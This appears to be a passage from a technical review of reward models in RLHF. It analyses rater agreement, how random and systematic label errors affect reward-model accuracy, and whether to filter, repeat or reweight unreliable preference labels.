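Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data added about 1.1 points of accuracy, and doubling the model size added about 1.8. At that rate, the eightfold increase from the smallest dataset to the largest added only 3.3 points, and gaining another 5 points from data alone would take about 1.5 million comparisons. The true number is probably higher, because the gains must shrink as accuracy nears the ceiling.

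The news result is less impressive than it looks. The reward model, trained only on Reddit summaries, matched raters on 66.5% of news pairs, close to the 66.9% agreement between raters. But the 66.9% has a standard error of more than 4 points, and a rule that always chooses the longer summary would have matched raters on 62.4% of these pairs, compared with only 54% to 57% on Reddit. Raters may have had good reason to prefer longer news summaries, which can cover more of the article, but a reward model can come close to 66.5% by judging only length.

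Stiennon and colleagues found a clearer sign of this bias by asking raters to improve summaries with small edits. Other raters, who didn't know which version was edited, preferred the edited one 84.1% of the time. The larger reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time, and the smaller one 79.4%. But when the edit made the summary shorter, the larger model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. This weakness has little effect on the overall scores because only about a quarter of the edits shortened the summary.

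The larger reward model was about as accurate as a person on this test, but its errors mostly fell on different pairs. In a more detailed breakdown with slightly different totals, the model preferred the edited summary on 83.7% of pairs and the raters on 85.6%. If their choices were otherwise independent, they would agree on 74% of pairs. They agreed on 76.7%.

The larger reward model wasn't better on every test. One test added the question "What should I do?" to human-written summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice. The smaller model preferred the version with the question about two thirds of the time, while the larger one usually rejected it. About 60% of the posts in the dataset came from relationship forums, where such a question often belongs, so the smaller model may have learned to reward it everywhere. The larger model did worse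 on another test, choosing a post's title over the same title repeated twice only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the smaller model.

### Better answers are harder to rank

Bai and colleagues found that their final reward model predicted raters' choices less accurately as their chat models improved. It correctly predicted 74% of choices between answers from the context-distilled starting model, 70% when the answers came from best-of-N sampling, and 67% when they came from RLHF models that the team retrained about once a week.

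Bai and colleagues offer several explanations. Telling two sophisticated answers apart may require more ability, the training data contained fewer excellent answers to learn from, and two excellent answers tend to have similar scores. The raters may also have disagreed more about the better answers. Bai and colleagues don't report how often raters agreed on each of the three sets, so 67% on the last set may have been as close to the limit set by rater disagreement as 74% was on the first. More data would help if the model had seen too few good examples, but not if it had already reached that limit.

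On the Anthropic researchers' own helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness comparisons, the reward model scored 86%, well above the human average of 75%. Averaging out individual mistakes could explain much of that gap. If each person is right on 75% of pairs and makes mistakes independently, a majority vote is right on 84% with three people and 90% with five, which is about the reward model's accuracy. The comparison is loose, because another team measured the 75% on different people, and the answer key reflects what Anthropic's researchers considered right.

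### Good predictions of shared habits

Reward models are trained to predict whatever most raters choose, including choices that come from shared habits. Suppose that on 90% of pairs, 83% of raters choose the better answer. On the remaining 10%, the worse answer is longer and 90% of raters choose it. Two raters then agree on 73% of pairs overall, much as they did in the summarisation study. A reward model that always picks the better answer matches a rater on 76% of pairs, while one that has also learned the raters' preference for longer answers matches a rater on 84%. The second model scores 8 points higher despite picking the worse answer more often. That gap is larger than the gain from doubling the training data seven times, at the rate measured in the summarisation study.

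The agreement rates from Bai and colleagues are compatible with this sort of learning but don't demonstrate it. On the 320 or so pairs that researchers also labelled, the reward model agreed with raters more often than with researchers, as expected of a model trained to predict raters. The agreement rates alone don't show whether the extra agreement came from sensible preferences that the researchers didn't share or from habits like the raters' liking for answers with web links that didn't work.

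OpenAI's InstructGPT project tested whether its reward models could predict the choices of raters whose data they weren't trained on. The team divided its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% ± 0.9 of the choices of raters in the held-out group, compared with 72.4% ± 0.4 for raters in the training groups. About 3 points of accuracy therefore seem to be specific to the raters in the training data, while the rest generalizes to other raters on the project.

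This is good evidence that a reward model does more than memorise a few people's quirks, but much weaker evidence that it has learned what a good answer is. All the raters had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, so a habit that came from the instructions or the hiring process would carry over to the fifth group just as well as sound judgement would.

### Predicting the public in 2025 and 2026

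Newer tests of reward models often use votes from ordinary users instead of hired raters. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The votes came from 6,120 people and covered 20 models, most of which had already been through some form of RLHF. The accuracy figures exclude ties. This test set, part of a benchmark called PPE, is still in use, for example in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026).

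*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that three older reward models scored 56.6%, 59.3% and 61.0% on this test, though all had scored above 90% on an earlier one, RewardBench. The paper leaves RewardBench out of one of its averages because RewardBench data are known to have leaked into training sets. Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Many RewardBench pairs set a correct answer against a deliberately flawed one, so nearly everyone would choose the same side, whereas Arena voters may split almost evenly between two good answers.

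Training a reward model on votes from the same website as the test choices improves its accuracy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared reward models trained on different public datasets. A model trained on 100,000 Arena votes predicted 69.4% of the PPE choices, and one trained on 55,000 votes predicted 67.1%. A model trained on a preference mix made for OLMo 2, an open language model, predicted 63.1%.

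But the order reverses on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model detects differences in content when length, formatting and style favour the worse answer. The two models trained on Arena votes scored 58.4% and 55.6%, and the OLMo 2 model scored 71.4%. This would be expected if voters respond to style and the reward model learns to do the same, but the datasets differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that explanation. The PPE scores may also be too high for Arena-trained models if their training data included some of the test pairs. Frick and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest collecting fresh votes.

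*DualEval* (2026) reports higher figures for two reward models tested on Arena pairs with a clear winner. A proprietary model predicted the vote on 73.9% of 195 coding pairs, 87.5% of 120 maths pairs, 71.5% of 200 miscellaneous pairs and 74.2% of 376 general ones. A public model scored between 57.3% and 70.8%, depending on the subject. Pooling all 891 pairs gives about 75% for the proprietary model and 62% for the public one. Each subject's figure has a standard error of roughly 2 to 4 points, but the gap between the models is too large to be chance in most subjects. Both did best on maths, perhaps because maths answers are often either right or wrong, so voters disagree less about them.

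Each Arena pair has only one vote, from the person who asked the question, so it is hard to tell how much reward models can still improve. If two voters would agree on 65% of such pairs, the highest possible accuracy is between 65% and 77%, and a score of 75% is close to the best possible. If they would agree on 75%, the highest possible accuracy could be as much as 85%. Showing the same pairs to more people would narrow the estimate, though the new voters would have to guess what the asker wanted.

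## How much harm do wrong labels do in training?

Wrong labels in the training set change what a reward model learns, while those in a test set make it look less accurate than it is. Random mistakes in training labels mainly shrink the differences between the model's scores, and more data can largely make up for them. Systematic mistakes do more harm, because the model learns them as if they were the raters' preferences.

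### Random flips shrink the score gaps

Suppose that a share $p$ of raters prefers answer A to answer B, and that random slips reverse a fraction $e$ of the labels. A label then favours A if the rater preferred A and didn't slip, or preferred B and did. The share of labels that favour A is

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Subtracting one half from each side gives $p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p-\tfrac12)$. As long as $e$ is below 50%, the more popular answer stays ahead, but its lead shrinks. If 88% of raters prefer A and 20% of labels flip, 73% of the labels favour A.

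Bradley–Terry training turns these shares into score gaps. An 88% preference corresponds to a gap of 2 and a 73% preference to a gap of 0.99, so the flips roughly halve the gap. With 20% of labels flipped, the gap cannot exceed $\log 4$, or 1.39, however bad the worse answer is, because even if every rater preferred A, only 80% of the labels would favour it.

Smaller gaps don't affect best-of-N sampling, which depends only on the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning maximizes the score minus a KL penalty weighted by $\beta$, so if flips halve the gaps and $\beta$ stays the same, the penalty counts for twice as much and the policy moves less. Halving $\beta$ would undo this if all gaps shrank by the same proportion, but larger gaps shrink proportionally more. With 20% of labels flipped, a gap of 1 keeps 57% of its size and a gap of 4 keeps only 33%. The reward model therefore penalizes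 serious faults too little relative to minor ones.

### How much more data flips require

If 60% of raters prefer A in a pair, the standard error of A's observed share with $n$ labels is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so A's 10-point lead over an even split reaches two standard errors at about 100 labels. If a quarter of the labels flip, A's share falls to 55%, which halves its lead, and reaching two standard errors takes about 400 labels. If 40% flip, A's share falls to 52% and it takes about 2,500 labels.

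In general, flips multiply the lead by $1-2e$, and the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the lead:

$$\text{labels needed} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

This approximation works best for close pairs. The table gives the multiple for several flip rates and how large true score gaps appear at each.

| Flip rate | A gap of 1 looks like | A gap of 2 looks like | A gap of 4 looks like | Largest possible gap | Labels needed |
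|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | no limit | 1× |
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.42 | 2.05 | 2.20 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.32 | 1.39 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 25× |

Flipping a quarter of the labels may lower accuracy only slightly, even if making up for it would take four times as much data. In the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, each doubling of the data added about 1.1 points of accuracy. At that rate, if flipping a quarter of the labels is like throwing away three quarters of the data, it would lower accuracy by about 2 points, and flipping 40% would lower it by about 5. This assumes that the network averages over many similar pairs and doesn't memorise individual labels.

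### Why flipped labels no longer fit the model

Score gaps in a Bradley–Terry model add up, so if A scores 2 points more than B, and B scores 2 more than C, then A scores 4 more than C. When 20% of the labels are flipped, they imply gaps of about 0.99 for each of the first two pairs, which add up to about 1.97, but a gap of only 1.32 between A and C. No three scores fit all of these gaps, so the trained scores are a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears.

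If every answer is compared with every other equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit still ranks them correctly despite random label flips. In that case, the fit ranks answers by their total wins, and the flips bring the expected totals closer together without changing their order.

When raters compare some pairs of answers but not others, flipped labels can make the ranking wrong. Suppose answers A, B, C and D to one prompt deserve scores of 4, 3, 1.5 and 0. Raters compare A with D, B with C, and C with D, but never A with B. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the fitted scores put A 1.32 points above D. They put B 0.80 above C and C 0.80 above D, so B is 1.61 above D after rounding. B therefore ranks above A, although 73% of raters would prefer A. More labels on the same three pairs would make this wrong ranking more certain.

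Most preference datasets contain only one pair per prompt, so this exact case is rare. But a reward model links prompts through features that their answers share, so something similar could still happen. If gross errors mostly appear in lopsided pairs and awkward phrasing in close ones, randomly flipped labels would lead the reward model to give too little weight to gross errors.

One remedy is to build the slips into the model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between clips of one or two seconds. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is far better. A random answer is right half the time, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5%, and the predicted probability becomes

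$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = 0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

The allowance for rater slips matters most when a label contradicts a large score gap. Suppose A scores 6 points more than B but the rater chose B. Under the ordinary loss, this label pushes the gap down with a force of almost 1, the maximum. With the allowance, the force is 0.04, because a slip could plausibly explain the label. If the gap is 1, the allowance only reduces the force from 0.73 to 0.61.

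The allowance works fully only if the assumed flip rate is right. If the true rate were 20%, a 4-point gap would appear to be 1.32 points, and allowing for a 5% rate would raise that to only 1.53.

### What happens when researchers flip labels on purpose

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the chosen and rejected answers at random in four public datasets. These were HH-RLHF from Bai and colleagues, votes from Chatbot Arena, the safety dataset SafeRLHF, and UltraFeedback, whose answers and rankings both came from language models. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters and concluded that performance holds up until 30–40% of labels are flipped.

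The results with 30% of labels flipped are less reassuring. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. But if a model's peak accuracy is 70%, guessing, which is right 50% of the time, already reaches 71% of that peak. Keeping 95% of the peak would mean an accuracy of about 67%, and keeping 79% would mean about 55%, barely better than guessing.

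The 79% result came from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on HH-RLHF. The chat version of the same model kept 93%, but its developers had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF, so it may have been relying on what it had learned before.

The formula for how much data is lost to wrong labels fits the SafeRLHF results reasonably well. Each doubling of that dataset added 2.4 to 4.7 points of accuracy. By the formula, flipping 30% of the labels is equivalent to losing 2.6 doublings, which should lower accuracy by 6 to 12 points. The observed losses were 6% to 15% of peak accuracy.

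Shen and colleagues also found that the predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as they flipped more labels. This is expected from the algebra, because a reward model that fits labels with 30% flipped should never predict a preference above 70%. Accuracy can still stay high because it depends only on which answer scores higher. Predictions moved towards 50% faster for HH-RLHF and the Arena votes than for the other datasets. The researchers take this as a sign that the original HH-RLHF labels may be noisier. Another possible reason is that HH-RLHF contains many pairs of very similar answers, whose scores would be close even with perfect labels.

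More surprisingly, calibration seemed to improve. With 30% of the labels flipped, the expected calibration error of a reward model trained on UltraFeedback fell from 0.183 to 0.086. This error is the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency, with predictions grouped by confidence.

Wrong labels can lower a reward model's calibration error without making it more trustworthy. Suppose a model is right on 80% of pairs but always 98% confident, so its calibration error is 0.18. If flipped labels reduce its confidence to 71% and its accuracy stays at 80%, the error falls to 0.09, but the model has gone from overconfident to underconfident.

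### Random labels on a seven-point scale

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model that learns which answer raters prefer and how strongly. Its training data, HelpSteer2, has seven levels of preference, from significantly worse to significantly better. They replaced some labels with random levels, then tested the resulting models on benchmarks whose answer keys were unchanged.

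A random level has a three-in-seven chance of favouring the right answer, a three-in-seven chance of favouring the wrong one, and a one-in-seven chance of being a tie, so corrupting a label doesn't always flip it. The second column converts the corruption rates into approximate flip rates, leaving out ties and assuming that the original labels were all correct.

| Labels replaced at random | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
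|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 23% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 36% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| All | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

A reward model trained with half its labels randomized still got about three quarters of RewardBench right, but only about a quarter of its labels were wrong, because a random label is correct about half the time. Accuracy falls gradually up to an equivalent flip rate of 36% and then steeply.

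The smaller differences may be chance. In another test, the researchers moved labels up or down by one level. RewardBench accuracy was 80.8% when they moved three quarters of the labels and 84.6% when they moved all of them, and it is hard to see why moving more labels would help. Results for single categories are even less reliable. On reasoning questions, the model trained on entirely random labels scored 66.8%, higher than the 61.9% scored by the model trained with only half of the labels randomized.

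Each of these one-level moves was equally likely to go up or down, so they favoured neither answer on average, although Afsharrad and colleagues call them systematic. A one-level move can also turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. The test therefore shows that raters can be vague about how much better an answer is without doing much harm, but not that a reward model will still work well if raters all lean the same way.

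### From noisy labels to a worse policy

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how wrong labels affect the language model itself. They first trained a large reward model on human comparisons and treated its judgements as correct. A smaller SFT model then wrote pairs of answers, the large reward model labelled them, and the researchers made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong. They trained the SFT model on these labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model on pairs of answers without first training a separate reward model. They then counted how often the large reward model preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original SFT model.

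When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, increasing that share by 10 percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The model still won more than half of its comparisons when 45% of labels were wrong, but less than half when the labels were random.

The formula for how much data noisy labels require predicts this pattern. Raising the noise from zero to 30% multiplies the number of labels needed by about six. Raising it from 40% to 45% takes the requirement from 25 to 100 times the noise-free number, and at 50% no amount of data is enough. The experiments kept the amount of data fixed, so the policy got worse as noise increased.

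Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise. One reversed labels at random, another made mistakes more likely when two scores were close, and the third added random errors to the scores before comparing them. All three did similar harm at the same overall error rate. But none of them consistently favoured a particular kind of answer, so we can't assume the same of raters with a shared bias. Because one reward model both supplied the correct labels and judged the results, the experiment couldn't detect errors it had learned from people.

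### What deliberate flips leave out

Human datasets already contain mistakes before anyone flips a label. If every pair has a correct answer, the 72% agreement in the summarisation study implies that about 17% of labels are wrong. Flipping 30% of such a dataset at random spoils some correct labels and repairs some wrong ones, so the total error rate becomes

$$0.17 \times 0.7 + 0.83 \times 0.3 \approx 0.37$$

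An experiment of this kind compares labels that are 37% wrong with labels that are already 17% wrong. Under the formula, labels that are 17% wrong require about 2.3 times as much data as perfect ones, and the further flips multiply that by 6.3.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found the opposite problem in a related field, where a program checks a language model's answers against a key. Earlier work had reported that a model could learn maths from an entirely wrong answer key and do almost as well as with a correct one. Zhu and Kang checked that key and found that at least 16% of its answers were right. After they removed these, training on the wrong key gave 8–10% lower accuracy than training on a correct one. Their study doesn't involve preferences, but it shows that training can seem robust to wrong labels when some of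 those labels are right and nobody has checked them.

They also measured the harm from mistakes that people had actually made. In a sample of 600 questions paired with database queries, they found and corrected 372 faulty examples. Models trained on the uncorrected sample were 5–12% less accurate.

Real mistakes also tend to cluster on hard pairs, which an average error rate can hide. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong overall, but all the mistakes fall on the harder half of the pairs, where the rate is 40%. The easier half then needs no extra data, while the harder half needs 25 times as much. A reward model could do well on a test full of obvious pairs after learning very little about close ones.

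This is one way random flips underestimate the harm from wrong labels. They can also overestimate it, because they reverse obvious choices that a careful rater would almost never get wrong. When two answers are nearly equal, preferring the slightly worse one does little harm in itself. But close pairs matter more as the policy improves, because most of its answers are then good.

An experiment with simulated robots shows how this can happen during training. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared human crowds' choices with labels computed from a hand-written reward function. Robots trained on the two kinds of label performed almost equally well until the last round of feedback. After that round, the robot learning to stand achieved 61% of the ideal reward with human labels and 96% with computed ones.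 The difference was smaller for walking (80% and 91%) and running (53% and 60%). The researchers concluded that people became less able to guide the robot as its behaviour approached the target.

In the first round, when both sets of labels covered the same clips and the robots moved almost at random, human labels worked better on all three tasks. Later rounds used different clips for each robot, so the final gap may not come entirely from the labels.

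### Random and systematic error

Fifty people judged each pair in that experiment, and the majority choice became the label. If each person were right 70% of the time and made mistakes independently, the majority would be right on more than 99% of pairs. Independent mistakes can therefore explain little of the gap unless people were close to guessing. Yet the robot that people trained to walk learned to run, with both feet off the ground at once. Either most of the crowd missed this or they judged the clips by a different criterion.

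Such errors are systematic, meaning they push labels in the same direction on the same kind of pair. Taking the majority of more labels reduces random errors but reinforces systematic ones. Suppose everyone prefers the better answer, but random slips reverse 40% of the labels. A single label is right 60% of the time, and the majority of 101 labels is right about 98% of the time. If instead nobody slips but 60% of raters prefer the worse answer because it is longer, going from one label to the majority of 101 raises the chance of a wrong result from 60% to about 98%.

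The harm done by an overall error rate of 10% therefore depends on the kind of error. If slips reverse a random tenth of all labels, training needs about 1.6 times as much data, according to the formula. If the errors instead come from a shared habit, such as choosing the longer answer on a tenth of the pairs, more data will only reinforce them.

Allowing for random answers doesn't help with this either, because it assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both directions. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences in simulated robotics, warns that using a Bradley–Terry model without knowing the teacher's systematic biases can lead to poor inferences about what the teacher wants.

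A bias towards longer answers is a familiar example. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model with 2 billion parameters on 40,000 comparisons. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted, the model chose correctly only 33.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Its scores had a correlation of 0.49 with length. This doesn't prove that the raters favoured length, since a network can also learn length as a shortcut when raters choose on content.

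Training the same kind of reward model on 400,000 comparisons instead of 40,000 raised its accuracy from 68.8% to 72.1% on held-back comparisons and from 59.9% to 73.8% on RewardBench's safety questions, but only from 37.3% to 38.0% on the benchmark's hard chat questions. If the model hadn't learned enough to answer the hard chat questions, its accuracy should have been near 50%. Accuracy this far below 50% suggests that something about the wrong answers consistently led the model to score them higher.

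## Is it better to filter, repeat or reweight unreliable labels?

Stiennon and colleagues found that removing the labels they trusted least generally made their reward model less accurate. In one attempt, they dropped labels below the confidence threshold they had set for each rater. Those labels improved the model less than confident ones did, but including them still made it more accurate. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

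### When a weak label is worth keeping

Suppose a pool contains $n$ labels that favour the better answer with probability $\tfrac12 + m$. The margin $m$ is the signal. Across the pool, the signal adds up in proportion to $nm$, while random variation grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, so the ratio of signal to noise is proportional to $m\sqrt{n}$. Now add $k$ labels from another group with margin $g$ and give every label equal weight. The ratio becomes

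$$\frac{nm + kg}{\sqrt{n+k}}$$

A small group of labels is worth keeping if its margin over chance, $g$, is more than half the pool's average margin, $m$.

Raters in the summarisation study agreed with researchers on about 73% of the training data, 23 points above chance. The break-even rate is half that margin above chance, or 61.5%. Even the least proficient raters reached about 65% on the hardest pairs, so their labels were worth keeping.

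The rule also explains why dropping weak raters neither helped nor hurt much. If a tenth of the labels came from raters at 65%, removing them would be like losing 3% of the data. Accuracy in the study rose about 1.1 points per doubling of the data, so the loss would be about 0.05 points, far too small to detect.

Whether to drop low-confidence labels depends on how many there are. Labels above the threshold should agree with researchers 80% of the time. If half of all labels were above it, the other half would have to agree about 66% of the time to produce the overall agreement rate of 73%. Keeping them would help, because the break-even rate for a group as large as the rest of the pool is about 62%, a little lower than for a small group. But if two thirds were above the threshold, the remaining third would agree only 59% of the time, and dropping them would be better.

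All this assumes that every label counts equally. If the raters' margins are known, it is best to weight each label in proportion to its rater's margin, and then any group that does better than chance adds useful information. The table shows how much this could matter, using the effective amount of data with equal weighting set to 100. In each row, half the labels come from a stronger group and half from a weaker one, and the average accuracy is always 73%.

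| Accuracy of the two groups | Drop the weaker group | Weight all labels equally | Weight by margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% and 70% | 64 | 100 | 102 |
| 80% and 66% | 85 | 100 | 109 |
| 85% and 61% | 116 | 100 | 127 |
| 90% and 56% | 151 | 100 | 155 |

Filtering beats equal weighting only when the groups of raters differ greatly in reliability, and in those cases weighting by reliability works better than filtering. The first two rows are more realistic for a team that has trained its raters and dismissed the worst, as the summarisation team did. Even in the last row, weighting would add only about 0.7 points of accuracy, assuming a gain of 1.1 points each time the data doubles.

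These calculations cover only random mistakes. A group of raters who share a habit could be well above the break-even rate overall and still do harm on the pairs that the habit affects.

### Three labels on one pair or one label on three pairs?

Stiennon and colleagues knew that the majority vote of three raters agreed with researchers more often than a single rater did, but they usually collected only one label per pair to cover more pairs. A simple calculation supports this choice.

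If a label that is always correct is worth one unit of information, the earlier reasoning about flipped labels implies that a label that is correct with probability $p$ is worth $(2p-1)^2$ units. If raters are right 83% of the time, as estimated earlier for the summarisation study, each label is worth 0.44 units. Three labels are then worth 1.32 units if each is on a different pair, but only 0.72 if they are combined by majority vote on a single pair, even though the majority is right 92% of the time.

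Repeated labels have diminishing returns because one pair can never yield more than one unit, however many people judge it. Labeling new pairs is still better when raters are less accurate, but the advantage is smaller. At 60% accuracy, three labels yield 0.12 units when spread over separate pairs and 0.09 when all three are on the same pair.

This assumes that new pairs cost nothing to prepare, which is nearly true when a language model writes both answers to an existing prompt. They cost more when specialists have to write the prompts or run tests before anyone can judge the answers. If labels are 83% accurate, collecting three per pair is better value once preparing a new pair costs more than about twice as much as labelling it once.

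Repeated labels are also worth collecting for a test set, where majority votes would raise a perfect reward model's score from 83% to 92% and make it easier to distinguish good reward models from each other. Measuring reliability also requires some repeats.

Measuring how raters split on every pair would be impractical. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate that estimating the split on one fairly close pair to within 10 points takes between 28 and 97 labels, depending on the split and the confidence required.

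### Filtering pairs instead of raters

A pair can be uninformative even if its rater is excellent. In the summarisation data, 22 raters compared two summaries of a post about a planned road trip across the US, and 11 chose each one, so a single label on this pair is close to a coin toss. On another pair, about a relationship with a married man, all 22 chose the same summary.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested how rater agreement on training pairs affects reward models. They made four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from pairs that several raters had judged in the summarisation study: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set matching the range of agreement in the original data, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267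 other pairs.

The set with a range of agreement produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set was clearly the worst. The low-agreement result fits the rule above, since near-even splits have almost no margin. But agreement can't be all that matters, or the high-agreement set would have produced the best model. Gooding and Mansoor argue that people agree most when one summary has an obvious fault, so a reward model can learn from such pairs without picking up finer distinctions.

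Expert ratings of news summaries give this some support. The high-agreement model's scores tracked the experts' ratings of factual consistency more closely than the mixed model's, with a rank correlation of 0.75 against 0.35. The mixed model did better on relevance (0.74 against 0.51) and coherence (0.54 against 0.35). Each set had only 2,000 pairs and these correlations have no error bars, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere. The study does have the advantage of using real disagreements among raters.

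Most datasets have one label per pair, so researchers have to guess which pairs are close. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, did this by training ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, with the data in a different order each time. For each pair, they averaged the ten score gaps between the chosen and rejected answers and called the result the preference strength. When a user asked for help with an outdoor running routine, for example, both answers asked what the user had in mind, and the preference strength was 0.003. When a user asked for a singer's home address and the rater preferred a refusal, the strength was 9.16.

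The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning the reward models scored the rejected answer higher even after training on the rater's choice. GPT-4 mostly agreed with the reward models. It agreed with the rater on 16% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest strength, 54% of those near zero and 96% of those with the highest.

Wang and colleagues then trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. Those trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. The strongest tenth did not give the best result, which is similar to what Gooding and Mansoor had found. When the researchers reversed the labels in the two weakest tenths, the models trained on them improved markedly.

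This doesn't prove that the reversed labels were mistakes. Suppose raters split 70–30 on every pair because their tastes differ. A perfect predictor of the majority would then disagree with 30% of single labels, even though nobody made an error. A reward model trained only on that 30% would learn the minority's preferences and predict the majority's less accurately than chance. Reversing those labels would help the model predict the majority, but it would also make the full dataset look unanimous. The correct score gap for a 70–30 pair is 0.85, whereas training on unanimous labels pushes the gap up without limit.

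The test may also favour the method, because Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to clean the validation set for their analysis. If GPT-4 and the reward models share a bias, perhaps towards longer answers, correcting labels in that direction would look like an improvement.

They also tried label smoothing, which is gentler. It treats each label as mostly but not entirely certain:

$$\text{loss} = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}) - \alpha\log\sigma(r_{\text{rejected}}-r_{\text{chosen}})$$

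With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the loss for one pair is lowest when the reward model gives the chosen answer a 90% probability, or a gap of 2.2 between the two rewards. On the strongest tenth of the data, an ordinary loss quickly fell to zero as the network learned surface patterns, and smoothing led to a significant improvement. On average, smoothing changes the loss in the same way as reversing a tenth of the labels at random, so it limits how confident the reward model can become but doesn't correct wrong labels. By contrast, the allowance for slips that Christiano and colleagues used lets the gap stay large when a label contradicts it.

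Lin and colleagues instead removed close pairs from HH-RLHF. They trained a first reward model on all the data, sorted the pairs by the gap between their scores, and trained a second reward model on those with larger gaps. They argue that a single label represents raters' preferences better when most raters would agree than when they would be closely split. A label for A is nearly accurate if 95% of raters would choose A, but it greatly exaggerates their preference if only 55% would.

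To check whether the gap was a reasonable guide, they asked GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each of 512 pairs twelve times. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all twelve times on more than half, and those unanimous verdicts matched the original labels 83% of the time. Among the fifth with the smallest gaps, it was unanimous on fewer than 40%.

They report that filtering gave better results with three open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. One of their measures, "calibrated accuracy", is the accuracy that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from the reward model's own score gaps. Training only on pairs with large gaps is likely to widen the gaps, so this measure could rise even if the reward model chose the right answer no more often. They also used GPT-4 rather than people to judge the final language models.

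The conflict with the summarisation study is smaller than it seems. Anthropic's raters agreed with its researchers on only about 63% of pairs, so the break-even rate was 56.5%, and some groups of HH-RLHF pairs were probably below it. Stiennon and colleagues had fewer bad labels to remove, and they removed them by rater and by stated confidence, neither of which isolates the pairs that raters labelled almost at random. Removing close pairs still discards useful evidence. If two answers differ only in tone and raters split evenly, the reward model can learn from the split that tone doesn't matter much.

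Discarding data does less harm when there is plenty of it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* started from 40 million preference pairs and trained its reward models on a curated 26 million. People verified some of the labels, and language models curated the rest using those labels as guidance. Dropping a third of such a large collection loses little. Random mistakes would mostly average out at that scale even without curation, so much of the benefit may come from removing systematic errors. Because language models did so much of the curation, the result is weak evidence about filtering human raters.

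### Estimating reliability and rewards together

Weighting raters by reliability requires knowing how reliable they are, and most datasets have no correct answers to check them against. Several algorithms therefore estimate the raters' reliability and the responses' scores together. They alternate between using the current scores to estimate which raters choose well and using those raters' choices to improve the scores.

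Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues published in 2013, adds one number per rater to the Bradley–Terry model. As Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, the probability that rater $s$ prefers A is

$$\beta_s\,\sigma(r_A-r_B) + (1-\beta_s)\,\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

A rater with $\beta_s = 1$ follows the scores, one with $\beta_s = \tfrac12$ chooses at random, and one with $\beta_s = 0$ reverses every preference. The original version needs some questions with known answers to set its starting values.

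The alternation is easiest to follow in a variant from *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* by Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026). They assume that a rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability $q$ and otherwise picks either option with equal probability. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Start with the same $q$ for every rater, say 0.8, and some initial scores.
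2. For each label, calculate the probability $\gamma$ that it was a real judgement. If $y$ is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice the rater made, then $\gamma = qy/\big(qy+(1-q)/2\big)$.
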